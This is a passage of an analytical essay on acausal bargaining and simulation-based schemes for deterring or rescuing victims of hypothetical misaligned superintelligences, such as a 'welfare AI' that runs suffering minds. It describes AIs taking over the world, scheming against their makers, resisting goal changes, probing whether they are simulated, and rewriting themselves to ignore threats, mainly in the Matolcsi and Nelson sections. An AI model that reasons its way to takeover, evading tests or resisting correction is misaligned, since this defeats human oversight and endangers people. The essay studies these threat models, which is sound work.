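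Surrogates are harder to use when there are many benefactors. Suppose 100 benefactors in different branches would each pay 1 unit to stop the same threat to create miserable minds. That threat could bring in 100 units. If each benefactor has chosen a different surrogate, a threat against one surrogate brings in only 1 unit, so the extortionist will go back to threatening misery. To prevent this, the benefactors would all have to choose the same meaningless object without communicating. Each might also be tempted to choose a different one, to avoid paying when someone threatened the shared one.

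Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. It now cares about spheres, so it has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate. Baumann suggests that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. An updateless benefactor wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats about spheres as seriously as threats about minds.

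A surrogate goal only redirects threats. The welfare AI isn't threatening anybody, so its 10²⁵ minds would go on suffering.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off and at least one better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the term. In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to send the army to claim the desert or use it only to defend the country's own borders. If both commissions claim the desert, they start a devastating war. The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do and don't want to tell them how much to demand.

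Each parliament can instead order its commission to leave the army at home and send only the leader, on condition that the other parliament gives the same order. Each also tells its commission to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were the war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, and should make the same choices. If both would have claimed the desert by force, both leaders now claim it in person, and nobody dies. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

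*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how payments can help. It starts with a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player 0, so the second player would never choose it. The players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, then act in the real game according to what they both wrote.

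| What the players write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", for example, the second concedes, and the first keeps 5 of the 8 units and hands over 3. If both write "dare", they actually crash with a probability of five in twelve and otherwise both swerve. Every payoff with the agreement is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither has to reveal what they would have done without the agreement, and neither can lose by agreeing.

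But the agreement has to be binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's players can commit together before the game, while distant AIs have no court or shared machine to hold them to a promise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on promises the players can later check were kept. Two civilizations at a border might be able to use these, but partners in an acausal trade could not, because they have no way to detect a broken promise.

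*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) comes closer to the acausal case. In its games, players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In one game, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get 0. Each assistant may insist on its favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. A renegotiation program makes the same demand, but if the demands clash and the other program proposes the same fallback, both accept it. Here they would meet in the third slot.

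DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by its own expectations if it is willing to renegotiate up to a floor, which is the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the meeting game the floor is 1 for each player, so a player gets at least what it would have got by yielding completely. The proof assumes, among other things, that nobody bargains harder against a program just because it is willing to renegotiate, and that programs can read each other's code exactly. A benefactor would have to rely on very good predictions instead of reading the code.

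An extortionist AI and a benefactor could use such a fallback. Suppose the AI insists on 5 units and the benefactor insists on paying nothing. Without a fallback, the AI spends 1 unit on building miserable minds and gets nothing in return. Both would be better off if the AI didn't build the minds, but the AI will agree to this only if the benefactor stays as likely to pay as before. A benefactor with less to fear from a failed negotiation may refuse more often, and then the AI is better off with a threat it carries out.

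The AI may also raise its demands. DiGiovanni's research agenda compares this to moral hazard, insured people's tendency to take more risks. A careful benefactor would join only if the AI demands no more than it would have if the benefactor had stayed out. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that the AI demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the benefactor would stay out. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't. This satisfies the weaker condition but not the stricter one. The higher demand makes a real conflict more likely if the AI encounters a counterpart that doesn't use these methods.

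When several improvements are possible, the parties must also agree on one, and each will prefer the one that favours it. The floor that DiGiovanni and colleagues found limits how much a party can lose in this dispute, but doesn't settle it. No safe Pareto improvement can make a sadist give up its victims for nothing, because that would leave the sadist worse off.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their designers could rule them out by accident. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to reach a human.

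## Offers made through simulations

Acausal trade can't influence the welfare AI if the AI reasons causally, or if its score doesn't count minds in regions it will never reach. A simulation-based offer might still work. Even an AI that cares only about its own territory has a reason to behave well if it may be in a simulation whose makers will reward it for doing so.

### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

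Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined a rogue AI whose only goal is to complete a calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware for it. People would promise in advance that, if they ended up with a friendly AI instead, they would have it build a copy of the rogue one with the same goal and observations. They would run the copy until it had to decide whether to destroy humanity, then let it finish the calculation if it became friendly or switch it off if it attacked. A real rogue AI that had read the promise on the internet couldn't rule out that it was the copy.

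Suppose the rogue AI has a 99 per cent chance of finishing if it uses the whole Earth, and a 95 per cent chance if it leaves people alone. It does better by sparing them if it puts the chance that it is the copy above about 4 per cent.

Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways this could fail. The AI might be unable to take the idea of being simulated seriously, or might ignore anything it regards as coercion. It might see so many other reasons someone would simulate it that nobody could predict what it would do. Perhaps nobody would offer enough to make even a small change of course worthwhile for it. An earlier list, from 2007, includes an AI that destroys the world before it considers the question. Nelson also found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which the villain, Dr Evil, may be a duplicate facing torture. Elga concluded, with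 some discomfort, that Dr Evil should let himself be deterred.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the approach "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave as the simulators would want. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* argues that an AI should expect an unknown number of nested simulations that test whether it is benevolent to humans. If so, an AI that passed one test still couldn't conclude that it was in the real world.

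### Matolcsi's scheme

Nelson relied mainly on the fear of being switched off. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* relies on payment instead. Matolcsi's scheme goes like this:

1. Humanity, or a civilization like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building a superintelligence. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, it can let life evolve on physical planets under a false sky and watch through tiny robots.
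3. In some of these worlds, an AI with other goals takes over, and the simulators watch what it does.
4. To earn the payment, the AI has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans alone. It also has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
5. It has to do this before it becomes clever or well informed enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it may not run tests to find out.
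6. The simulators check the new code. If the commitment is sound, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets, on which it may do much as it likes provided it tortures nobody.
7. An AI that harms the humans or starts testing gets at most a server to run on.

An AI in base reality, a world that nobody is simulating, faces the same choice. If it makes the commitment, it can then conquer the rest of the universe. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that it isn't in a simulation, because few simulators would bother to create so large a world. But by then the commitment will be part of its code.

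Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that cares only about its own survival. If it hands power to a successor that shares human values, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it merely spares the humans, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and if it does neither, at most 25 per cent. He would give at least as good a reward to an AI that could have schemed against its makers but instead let them correct its goals. Otherwise the offer would give AIs a reason to seize power so that they could be rewarded for handing it back.

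### When an AI with linear goals accepts

Let *s* be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation, *P* the payment, and *L* what it gives up if it is in base reality. It gives up nothing of value in a simulation, because simulated planets don't count towards its goal. It accepts when *s* × *P* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *L*. If it is offered ten planets for one, it accepts when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. The 10 per cent threshold given earlier is higher because it includes the loss of the planet in both cases.

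The AI may also doubt that simulators would keep their word. If it thinks they would do so half the time, *s* has to be above about 17 per cent, and if it thinks they would do so one time in ten, above 50 per cent.

The value of *s* depends on how many simulations there are. Suppose a share *a* of civilizations get their AI right, each of those runs *n* simulated takeovers, and every other civilization loses control to a real AI. The ratio of simulated to real takeovers is then *a* × *n* to 1 − *a*. In Matolcsi's example, half of all civilizations succeed and each runs two simulations, so two-thirds of the AIs that take over are in simulations. In general, the AI accepts when *a* × *n* × *P* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *L*.

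Since *n* × *P* is the total that a successful civilization gives away, an AI with linear goals doesn't care whether the civilization runs one simulation and gives ten million planets or runs a million simulations and gives ten planets for each. Matolcsi accepts this, but isn't convinced that the first AI to take over will calculate so strictly. Like a person, it might be swayed more by how likely it is to be in a simulation than by the size of the reward, so he prefers many simulations with a small reward for each.

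The table shows the smallest total offer that would work. The last column is for decent treatment of every mind in the welfare AI's territory, which lowers the AI's score by 3 per cent. It assumes that the successful civilization's territory is the same size.

| Share of civilizations that succeed | To spare one planet | For decent treatment everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 3% of the payer's territory |
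| 10% | 9 planets | 27% |
| 5% | 19 planets | 57% |
| 1% | 99 planets | 297%, which is impossible |

If fewer than about 2.9 per cent of civilizations succeed, a successful one could not secure decent treatment everywhere, even by offering everything it has. It could still get one planet spared if only one civilization in a million succeeded, because it would need to offer about a million planets, which is a small part of one galaxy.

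Matolcsi admits that an AI may lose more than a planet by leaving the humans alive. The fastest way to start colonizing space might be to turn the Earth into a factory for probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. He cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year's delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. He puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million if aliens are expanding towards us. He thinks that enough people would want to save their families for humanity to set aside one part in ten million. By the rule above, that would compensate an AI for a year's delay if more than one civilization in eleven succeeded.

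### What the scheme would ask of the welfare AI

Matolcsi proposes bargaining for survival, but the welfare AI's victims are already alive. To help them, the simulators would instead have to reward the AI for committing never to create or keep suffering minds anywhere in its territory, even if doing so would raise its score. The reward would be territory that the AI could fill with contented minds.

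Matolcsi comes closest to this when he considers AIs with goals that he finds abhorrent. He would look for a substitute that the AI values as much as what it wanted. An AI that loves fox hunting, for instance, might get 30 planets instead of 10 but be allowed to hunt only robot foxes that feel nothing. He would offer much more to an AI that wanted to fill the universe with something terrible, if it guaranteed not to do the worst of it. He accepts that no compromise may be possible with some AIs.

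This kind of offer could work even if the welfare AI's score covers only a register of its own population, because simulators can give the AI real computers and let it continue the register there. The AI can also accept using ordinary causal reasoning, because if it is in a simulation, its good behaviour causes the reward.

The commitment is harder to write. An observer can see whether an AI has kept a commitment to leave the humans on Earth alone, but the welfare AI already scores a terrified mind with a perfect report as satisfied. If the AI defined suffering by its score, the commitment would rule out almost nothing. Matolcsi answers a similar worry by saying that the AI only has to predict what the simulators would approve of, much as it learned to predict human approval in training. The welfare AI could therefore commit to treating minds as the simulators would want.

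The AI would have to do so after it takes over but before it can tell what kind of world it is in. The simulators would judge the AI by its code, not its later conduct, so they could stop each simulation before it had built any frightened minds. But the offer comes too late in two cases.

An AI that knows it is in base reality gives zero probability (*s*) to being in a simulation, so no offer is large enough. Even if *s* were one in a million, the simulators would have to offer it 30,000 times its territory to make up for a 3 per cent loss. An AI that has run suffering minds around many stars for a million years is in roughly this position, because hardly anyone would simulate so much. The scheme can therefore prevent locked-in suffering, but it can end suffering that has already begun only if the AI is updateless.

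The other is an AI that locked in its goal earlier. Its stored original version would audit it and remove any new commitment that conflicts with the score, so the AI has to make the commitment before it stores that version. An early critic of Nelson's proposal pointed out that, before it first looked at the outside world, a rogue AI could also rewrite itself so that it could not understand such threats. This is a gamble, because the AI gets nothing if it is in a simulation, but it makes sense for an AI that starts out nearly sure that it isn't.

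The amount the AI would demand might be less of a problem if it suspected that its simulators were much richer than it could ever be. Matolcsi suggests simulating worlds like ours inside much smaller universes, so that AIs learn to expect a bigger world outside. Suppose the welfare AI is in base reality but gives 1 per cent credence to simulators who own a thousand times as much territory as it can see. It would accept an offer of three times its visible territory, which would be only 0.3 per cent of theirs. But successful civilizations in other branches of our universe are no richer than the AI could become, so it would be acting on a mistake.

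### Suffering inside the simulations

A simulation good enough to fool an AI may contain people who can suffer. Matolcsi proposes a rule that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans and animals to be actors from outside, or philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. If an AI could detect the substitution, he would compensate everyone who suffered with a good enough afterlife. He notes that some people don't think every harm can be compensated this way.

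The AI in the simulation has to be real in every respect, including sentience. If simulators refused to create sentient AIs, a sentient AI would know it was in base reality, and the offer would not influence it. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that is always miserable but doesn't want to be switched off. It could conclude that it wasn't in a simulation, since humane simulators would never have made it. He would accept that the offer fails for such an AI rather than create one.

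The welfare AI could try to exploit the simulators' scruples by building one frightened mind and waiting to see whether anybody stepped in. If nobody did, it would have strong evidence that it was in base reality. But if it were in a simulation, the test would break the rules and lose the reward, so the AI would do no better by testing than by refusing the offer outright.

Suppose the simulators can't avoid creating real people, and run 100,000 simulations with 10 billion people in each. That makes 10¹⁵ people, one for every 10 billion of the welfare AI's 10²⁵ victims. Even if all of them suffered as badly and for as long as the victims, the simulations would reduce expected suffering if they had more than a one in 10 billion chance of changing the AI's behaviour. The trade-off is less favourable if the simulators need physical planets on which life evolves, because each would add hundreds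 of millions of years of animal suffering. The argument also won't persuade anyone who thinks it wrong to make some people miserable to spare others.

### The entropy objection

Nate Soares argues in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an AI would be almost certain it wasn't in a simulation, no matter how many simulations humans could run. His argument uses entropy, which measures how widely a guess is spread. A guess with *N* bits of entropy is as uncertain as one spread evenly over 2^*N* possibilities.

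The simulators don't know which AIs took over in the branches where their counterparts failed, so they have to choose from 2^*N* plausible ones. Soares says an AI that gives probability *p* to being in base reality should give only about *p* × 2^−*N* to being in a simulation, because the simulators would have had to pick that AI out of all the others. To get *s* above 1/11 while offering ten planets per simulation, they would have to run about 2^*N*/10 simulations and give away about 2^*N* planets in total. If *N* is 30, that is about a billion planets. If *N* is 70, it is about 10²¹, or most of the planets in the reachable universe if each of the 15 billion galaxies implied by Ord's figures has 100 billion planets.

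Soares compares this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Anyone can write down a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost none of those arrangements would, like the real one, return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, simulators can easily produce plausible-looking worlds, but they can't restrict themselves to ones that physics would have produced.

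Matolcsi replies with an example that has no quantum branches. One AI wants paperclips, another wants corkscrews, and they have different code and histories. God tells both that they are the only AIs in existence and that aliens in another galaxy are simulating one of them. If the simulated AI gives up a simulated planet, it will get ten real ones. If the real AI gives up a planet, it will get nothing in return. By giving up a planet, each AI has an even chance of gaining ten planets or losing one, an average gain of 4.5, so both do it. The aliens have influenced the real AI without copying it or knowing what it wants.

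Soares thinks the example goes wrong when God says there are only two AIs and implies that they have similar weight. A real AI gets no such assurance; it sees a world that fits a simple history going back to the Big Bang, and it knows that simulators could have chosen any of 2^*N* others.

Matolcsi answers that the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. It can't work out which worlds physics tends to produce, so its own world is equally surprising to it in base reality and in a simulation, and the factor of 2^−*N* applies to both. In his example with two simulations for each success, the AI starts with a credence of two-thirds that it is in a simulation. It then learns that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes and that one of them is called Sam Altman. Each fact is as unexpected in a simulation as in base reality, so its credence stays at two-thirds.

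If simulators guess too broadly at which kinds of AI are real, an AI should lower its odds of being in a simulation only if it can tell that it is a real kind. Suppose physics produces 2³⁰ kinds of young AI, all equally often, while the simulators draw from 2⁵⁰ kinds that include them. Any particular real kind then appears in the simulations 2²⁰ times less often than it would if the simulators knew which kinds were real. An AI that could recognise itself as a real kind should therefore divide its odds by that factor, about a million, but one that can't tell real kinds from merely plausible ones shouldn't change its odds.

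Soares thinks the AI may assume that its world is real even though it can't check. Otherwise, he says, it would have to take seriously the possibility that it is a Boltzmann mind, a chance arrangement of matter with false memories, and an AI that believed this couldn't take over the world. He concedes that this step is inelegant and that nobody has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about such questions. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges they both trusted would side with him, and Soares was willing if they could agree on judges and terms.

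Matolcsi's argument seems stronger for a young AI. A simulated AI could assume, on exactly the same evidence, that its world is a real kind, and it would be wrong. If two-thirds of the AIs that take over are in simulations, two-thirds of the AIs that reason as Soares recommends are mistaken. Soares's objection gets stronger as an AI becomes able to work out what physics would produce, which is another reason the commitment has to come early.

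### Whether the offer is a threat

Soares also argues that simulating AIs adds nothing to an ordinary acausal trade. An AI that cares about the outside world responds only to what it gains or loses in that world, however many copies of it are in simulations. An AI that cares about how its own copies fare would regard the offer as a threat and ignore it.

Suppose there is one real AI and nine simulated ones. The real AI would score 100 if nobody interfered, but complying lowers its score to 97. Each simulated AI gets 10 if it complies and nothing if it refuses.

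| | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes an offer | 100 | 100 |
| Offer made, all refuse | 100 | 10 |
| Offer made, all comply | 187 | 18.7 |

An AI that adds up the scores benefits from the offer. Once the simulations exist, an AI that averages the scores does better by complying than by refusing, but it would have done better still if nobody had run them. Simulators would have no reason to run them for an AI that was sure to refuse, so the averaging AI has a motive to be one that is sure to refuse.

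Matolcsi replies that he is bargaining with AIs that want paperclips, not AIs that care about the average experience of their copies, and that he never threatens to destroy any paperclips. His reply also applies to the welfare AI, because its score is a total, not an average. The reply is less convincing for an AI that wants only to survive and has a 75 per cent chance of being switched off if it refuses.

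Another commenter warns that mature superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones. This commenter would rather drop the simulations and rely on acausal trade alone. Matolcsi doubts that the first AI to take over will be sophisticated enough to trade that way. It may well reason causally, and then the possibility that it is in a simulation might influence it even though acausal trade would not.

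### Rival simulators and broken promises

An AI that had taken over could also run simulations. One commenter imagines it running simulations that take little compute, in which young AIs kill everyone and go unpunished, to convince its younger self that doing the same is safe. If the AI is much more likely to win than humans are, it can run far more simulations than humans can.

But a reward from its older self shouldn't change what an AI with a linear goal does. Suppose the older self gives planets to simulated AIs that refuse the humans' offer, so that they can fill them with paperclips. The older self would have filled those planets with paperclips anyway, so refusing adds none, while complying still earns planets from the humans. An AI that cares about its own survival is different. As Matolcsi acknowledges, it might conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let all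 the copies live forever. A welfare AI that counts only its own register could do much the same.

Simulators with other aims may also exist. Matolcsi doubts that the AI would consider many of them as probable as a successful human civilization. For the welfare AI, the worst rivals would be simulators who reward cruelty, and it would have to weigh their likely rewards against those from humane simulators.

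Humans may not keep the promise either. Nelson called this a credibility gap, and in 2007 he had proposed an "Open Promise" that was meant to be small enough for people to honour. They would commit to whatever promise a future AI judged most useful, provided that it took no more than about 0.001 per cent of their resources. The promise would also have to improve humanity's prospects by at least 0.001 per cent, for example by lowering the risk of destruction from 50 per cent to 49.9995 per cent.

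Matolcsi says he wants to bind his future self because he now fears for people he loves. A million years after a success, ten planets might seem like a lot to give up to save one in another branch. A critic compares this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi replies that a rich adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. The critic answers that money matters less to us the more we have, whereas future utilitarians might have a good use for every planet. Matolcsi settled on a weaker commitment, to go ahead if no serious new drawback appears and the pros and cons still look roughly as they did in 2024.

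People who want to relieve suffering may be more reliable on this point, because their motive doesn't depend on being in danger themselves and so needn't fade once their own civilization is safe. But they would have to give up far more than a hundred-millionth.

### Simulations as market research

Tom Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic, argues that an acausal trader would want to simulate a world like ours, just before civilization can lock in deals. The sceptic objects that people might simulate Earth for entertainment or social science. Davidson replies that any such simulation would still show who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade, and that whoever ran it could sell this information to traders in the same universe.

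This would help a rescuer guess the peculiar goals that AI designers create by mistake, which is one of the hardest parts of acausal payment. Suppose a benefactor simulates 10,000 worlds on the verge of superintelligence and finds that 30 of them produce an AI with a scoring rule like the welfare AI's. It could devote about 0.3 per cent of its effort to AIs of that kind instead of dividing its payments evenly among every distorted goal it can imagine. This wouldn't require fooling any particular AI, but the sample would have to resemble the real distribution, so Soares's doubt about what simulators can know would also apply.

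One reply to Davidson points out that information from other people's simulations might be less useful because someone who simulates for entertainment might run an event ten times and keep the most exciting result, which would bias the sample. Others say that people often produce information useful to someone else without selling it, and that simulators might use what they learn to divide the gains from ordinary bargains instead of acausal ones.

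One participant says we can't be confident that acausal trade happens at all, because every known decision theory has serious flaws. The reply is that even causal decision theory permits some trade through simulations, and that a few powerful agents taking part would be enough.

The same doubter raises a free-rider problem. There are too many civilizations to simulate them all, so traders would study a sample and use the statistics to decide whom to reward. A civilization that gave nothing would then receive nearly as much as one that gave generously, and trade might collapse. The solution suggested on Davidson's side of the thread is to reward only those simulated civilizations that are generous to the ones they simulate in turn. If there are 10¹² civilizations and each simulates a million, each will appear in about a million simulations, so an ungenerous civilization would lose about a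 million rewards. This works only if enough civilizations adopt the same rule, and the thread doesn't settle whether they could do so without communicating.

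## Copying the victims into better circumstances

Payments and simulation-based offers help only if the AI changes its behaviour, but Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, proposes a rescue that doesn't require this. Benevolent superintelligences elsewhere would create many painless copies of a victim's next moment of experience. If those copies continue her life as much as the mind the AI still holds does, she should expect to find herself as one of them. Since the method requires no contact with the victim, Turchin would also use it for people and animals that died in agony long ago.

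### The steps and the odds

The method relies on indexical uncertainty. In Turchin's illustration, 100 copies of a person wake in boxes that look the same from inside. Ninety-nine of the boxes are red outside and one is green. Under the self-sampling assumption, each copy should be 99 per cent confident that its box is red. Turchin applies the same reasoning to what a person will experience next:

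1. At time *t*, a mind suffers in a cruel AI's simulation, somewhere the rescuers can never reach.
2. A benevolent superintelligence creates 1,000 versions of her next moment. Each remembers the pain at *t* but no longer feels it, or feels much less of it.
3. The cruel AI also creates her next moment, in which the pain goes on.
4. The rescuer continues the lives of its 1,000 copies, easing whatever pain and painful memories remain. Later it merges some of them to save computation.
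5. The rescuer repeats all this for the mind that is still suffering at *t* + 1, and for every moment after that.

At *t*, 1,000 of the victim's 1,001 continuations are free of the pain, so her chance of relief is about 99.9 per cent (the paper prints "0.999%"). Her chance of still being in the AI's simulation after two moments is about one in a million. Even with a single copy per moment, that chance would be one in 1,024 after ten moments. With *n* copies per moment, she should expect 1/*n* further moments of pain on average, however long the AI intends to keep her.

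The victim doesn't need to know about the rescue. The rescuer can also work billions of years later or in another branch, because on Turchin's theory one moment doesn't have to cause the next.

### Making every possible mind

The rescuers don't know who is suffering, so Turchin proposes that they create the next moment of every possible mind. He builds on a thought experiment by Paul Almond, in which a technician fills a blank brain-scan file with random bits from a quantum device. Under the many-worlds interpretation, every possible file then appears in some branch. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin assumes a mind is about 10¹⁵ bytes and puts the chance of generating a particular one at 1 in 2^(10¹⁵). A byte is eight bits, so the exponent should be eight times larger.

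Nearly all such files would be gibberish, and most of those that came close to a real person would be damaged versions of that person and might suffer. Turchin would therefore start from a general model of the human mind, so that any random settings produce a workable person. He would also put the random choices into a simulated life history, so that memories and character fit together. But a model of ordinary humans might leave out the minds that the welfare AI designed to use as few resources as possible.

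No single universe could hold all these minds, so the rescuers would have to divide the work by acausal coordination. In Turchin's example, Bob wants to bring back a dead friend but can't remember whether the friend's surname was Smith or Simpson, so he lets a quantum coin decide. In another universe, where the friend had the other name, Bob's counterpart does the same. Each version of the friend comes back in half the branches of each universe, and the two halves add up to a full measure, although neither Bob knows whether he has revived his own friend. The rescuers would likewise pick minds at random and trust others to pick the rest.

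If quantum branching determines which minds are picked, every mind gets its exact share. If the rescuers are in separate universes without such branching, some victims will never be picked. With as many random picks as there are possible minds, about 37 per cent of minds would be missed. Reducing that to 0.1 per cent would take about seven picks per mind.

Turchin would also save work by ignoring pain that people can bear, such as the pain of childbirth. If someone can bear agony for two seconds, the rescuers could create an exit every two seconds instead of at every moment.

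### Which continuation is the victim?

Turchin holds that a later moment continues an earlier one if it includes a memory of it, so one moment can have many continuations. People who think identity depends on a continuing brain or physical process would say that the copies are other people and the victim gains nothing. Turchin answers that these people have less to fear from s-risks, because on their view no AI could bring them back to torture them after they died. That may reassure someone alive today, but it doesn't help the welfare AI's victims. The AI built them and keeps them running, so they suffer whether or not a copy can be the same person as its original.

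Even if all the copies continue the victim's life, she may not escape. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines you lying unconscious beside your duplicate while someone swaps the two bodies bit by bit. He argues that the same person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. By this reasoning, the victim wakes in all 1,000 good places and the terrible one, rather than in one of them by chance. Turchin thinks the good moments would dilute the bad ones on such a view, but the same person would still go through the bad ones.

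If no self lasts longer than a moment, nobody can be moved into better circumstances. Turchin's scheme works only if a self lasts, can continue in any of the copies, and finds itself in only one of them, as if picked at random.

### Whether more copies change what to expect

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) shows how strange this lottery would be. In its thought experiment, you are a computer program with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a quantum lottery. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, lets them enjoy the news for ten seconds and then merges them. If every copy counts equally, winning has a weight of 10¹² × 10⁻⁹, or 1,000, against about 1 for losing. You should then be 99.9 per cent sure of experiencing a win, which equals the victim's chance of relief.

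One can avoid this conclusion by denying that more copies mean more experience, by letting the probabilities be inconsistent, or by treating personal identity as arbitrary. Turchin admits that his scheme needs the "anthropic magic" to work. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* measures expectation by how many chocolate bars someone would give up now for the sake of future copies, and concludes that copying wouldn't make the author expect to win.

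In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, one participant says they spent years trying to make such probabilities work before deciding that agents who can copy and merge themselves should not use them. Updateless decision theory already avoids them. Yudkowsky was reluctant to give them up. He wrote that he could resolve to care only about the future selves who win the lottery, but he would still wake up and see the losing numbers, so some rule seems to govern what he sees next. Twelve years later, the participant knew of no significant progress in identifying that rule.

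Turchin accepts that updateless theories may reject his method. He suggests that a victim unsure about the philosophy could still give it a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working, which he says is better than the odds many cancer treatments offer.

Even if copies shift expectations, they may not all count equally. If the rescuers' branches have a thousandth of the measure of the cruel AI's branches, 1,000 copies only balance the original, and the victim's chance of relief is 50 per cent. Turchin also considers that a mind might count for more if it runs on more energy. That would favour the rescuers, since the welfare AI's minds use so little.

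Philosophers also disagree about whether identical copies have separate experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that they do "Duplication" and the view that they share a single experience "Unification". On Unification, 1,000 identical copies would count once, and the odds would again be even unless the rescuers made each copy slightly different. Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that an infinite universe probably already contains every possible brain state, so if Unification were true, hurting someone could never add to the world's pain.

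### Outnumbering the cruel AIs

Turchin assumes that benevolent AIs have perhaps a million times the resources of cruel ones, because an AI becomes cruel only through an unlikely mistake, such as a plus sign in its goal that should have been a minus. He cites the fact that most people today are not in agony as evidence that cruel AIs are rare. This rules out a world in which 99 per cent of observers are in hell, but he concedes that it doesn't rule out one in which half are. There may also be many more ways to get welfare slightly wrong, as the welfare AI's designers did, than to reverse its sign.

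An advantage of a million to one may not be enough anyway, because the rescuers have to spread their effort over all possible minds while a cruel AI can choose its victims. Suppose the cruel AIs hold only one kind of mind in a billion. The rescuers' advantage then falls to one to 1,000 for each victim, which gives her a 0.1 per cent chance of relief. Turchin recognises the extreme case, in which an AI uses the resources of a whole observable universe on one randomly chosen person and the rescuers probably fail to free her. The welfare AI would concentrate its resources unintentionally, because it builds the same mind over and over, one that needs few resources. The rescuers could concentrate on that mind too, but they would have to guess the AI's peculiar goal, as they would to trade with it.

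A cruel AI might also make more copies of its victims to win them back. Turchin doubts that cruel AIs could cooperate on this, because they might be cruel for different reasons and the benevolent AIs could predict any acausal agreement they reached. The welfare AI has no reason to respond, since its score depends on what its minds report, not on where they should expect to be next. A sadistic AI might respond, and if it doubled the number of its victims to improve its odds, there would be twice as much suffering, even if each victim still had a 99 per cent chance of relief.

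### The suffering that remains

The main objection is that the original mind still suffers. Turchin first described his method in a forum post, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, in which the rescuer copied the moment of suffering itself and then relieved the copies. The table compares how that version and the later one work for a single victim.

| | Suffering moments at *t* | Suffering moments at *t* + 1 | Relieved moments at *t* + 1 | Victim's chance of relief |
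|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier version | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Later version | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Turchin admitted that the earlier version would multiply suffering about a thousandfold. He defended it by saying that very short pain should count for less, since anyone can bear a tenth of a second. A commenter replied that a tenth of a second of pain is a tenth as bad as a full second. Another suggested that something has gone badly wrong if a method of preventing s-risks involves simulating huge numbers of people in agony. Rescuers working through all possible minds would also create victims that no cruel AI had ever held, just to save them.

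In the later version, the rescuer creates only the next moment, when the pain has stopped. But Turchin wants severe pain to fade gradually, so that each copy is similar enough to the victim to continue her life. If each copy starts with 1 per cent of the pain, 1,000 copies together contain ten times as much pain as the original moment. With that many copies, the rescue adds more pain than the original moment held if each copy starts with more than 0.1 per cent of it.

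No version removes any suffering. After ten rounds with 1,000 copies each, the victim's chance of still being in the AI's simulation is about one in 10³⁰, but a mind that remembers all ten moments of pain certainly exists there. The welfare AI still holds 10²⁵ such minds, as many as if nobody had tried to help. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. The existence of a happy copy doesn't seem to make the torture less wrong either.

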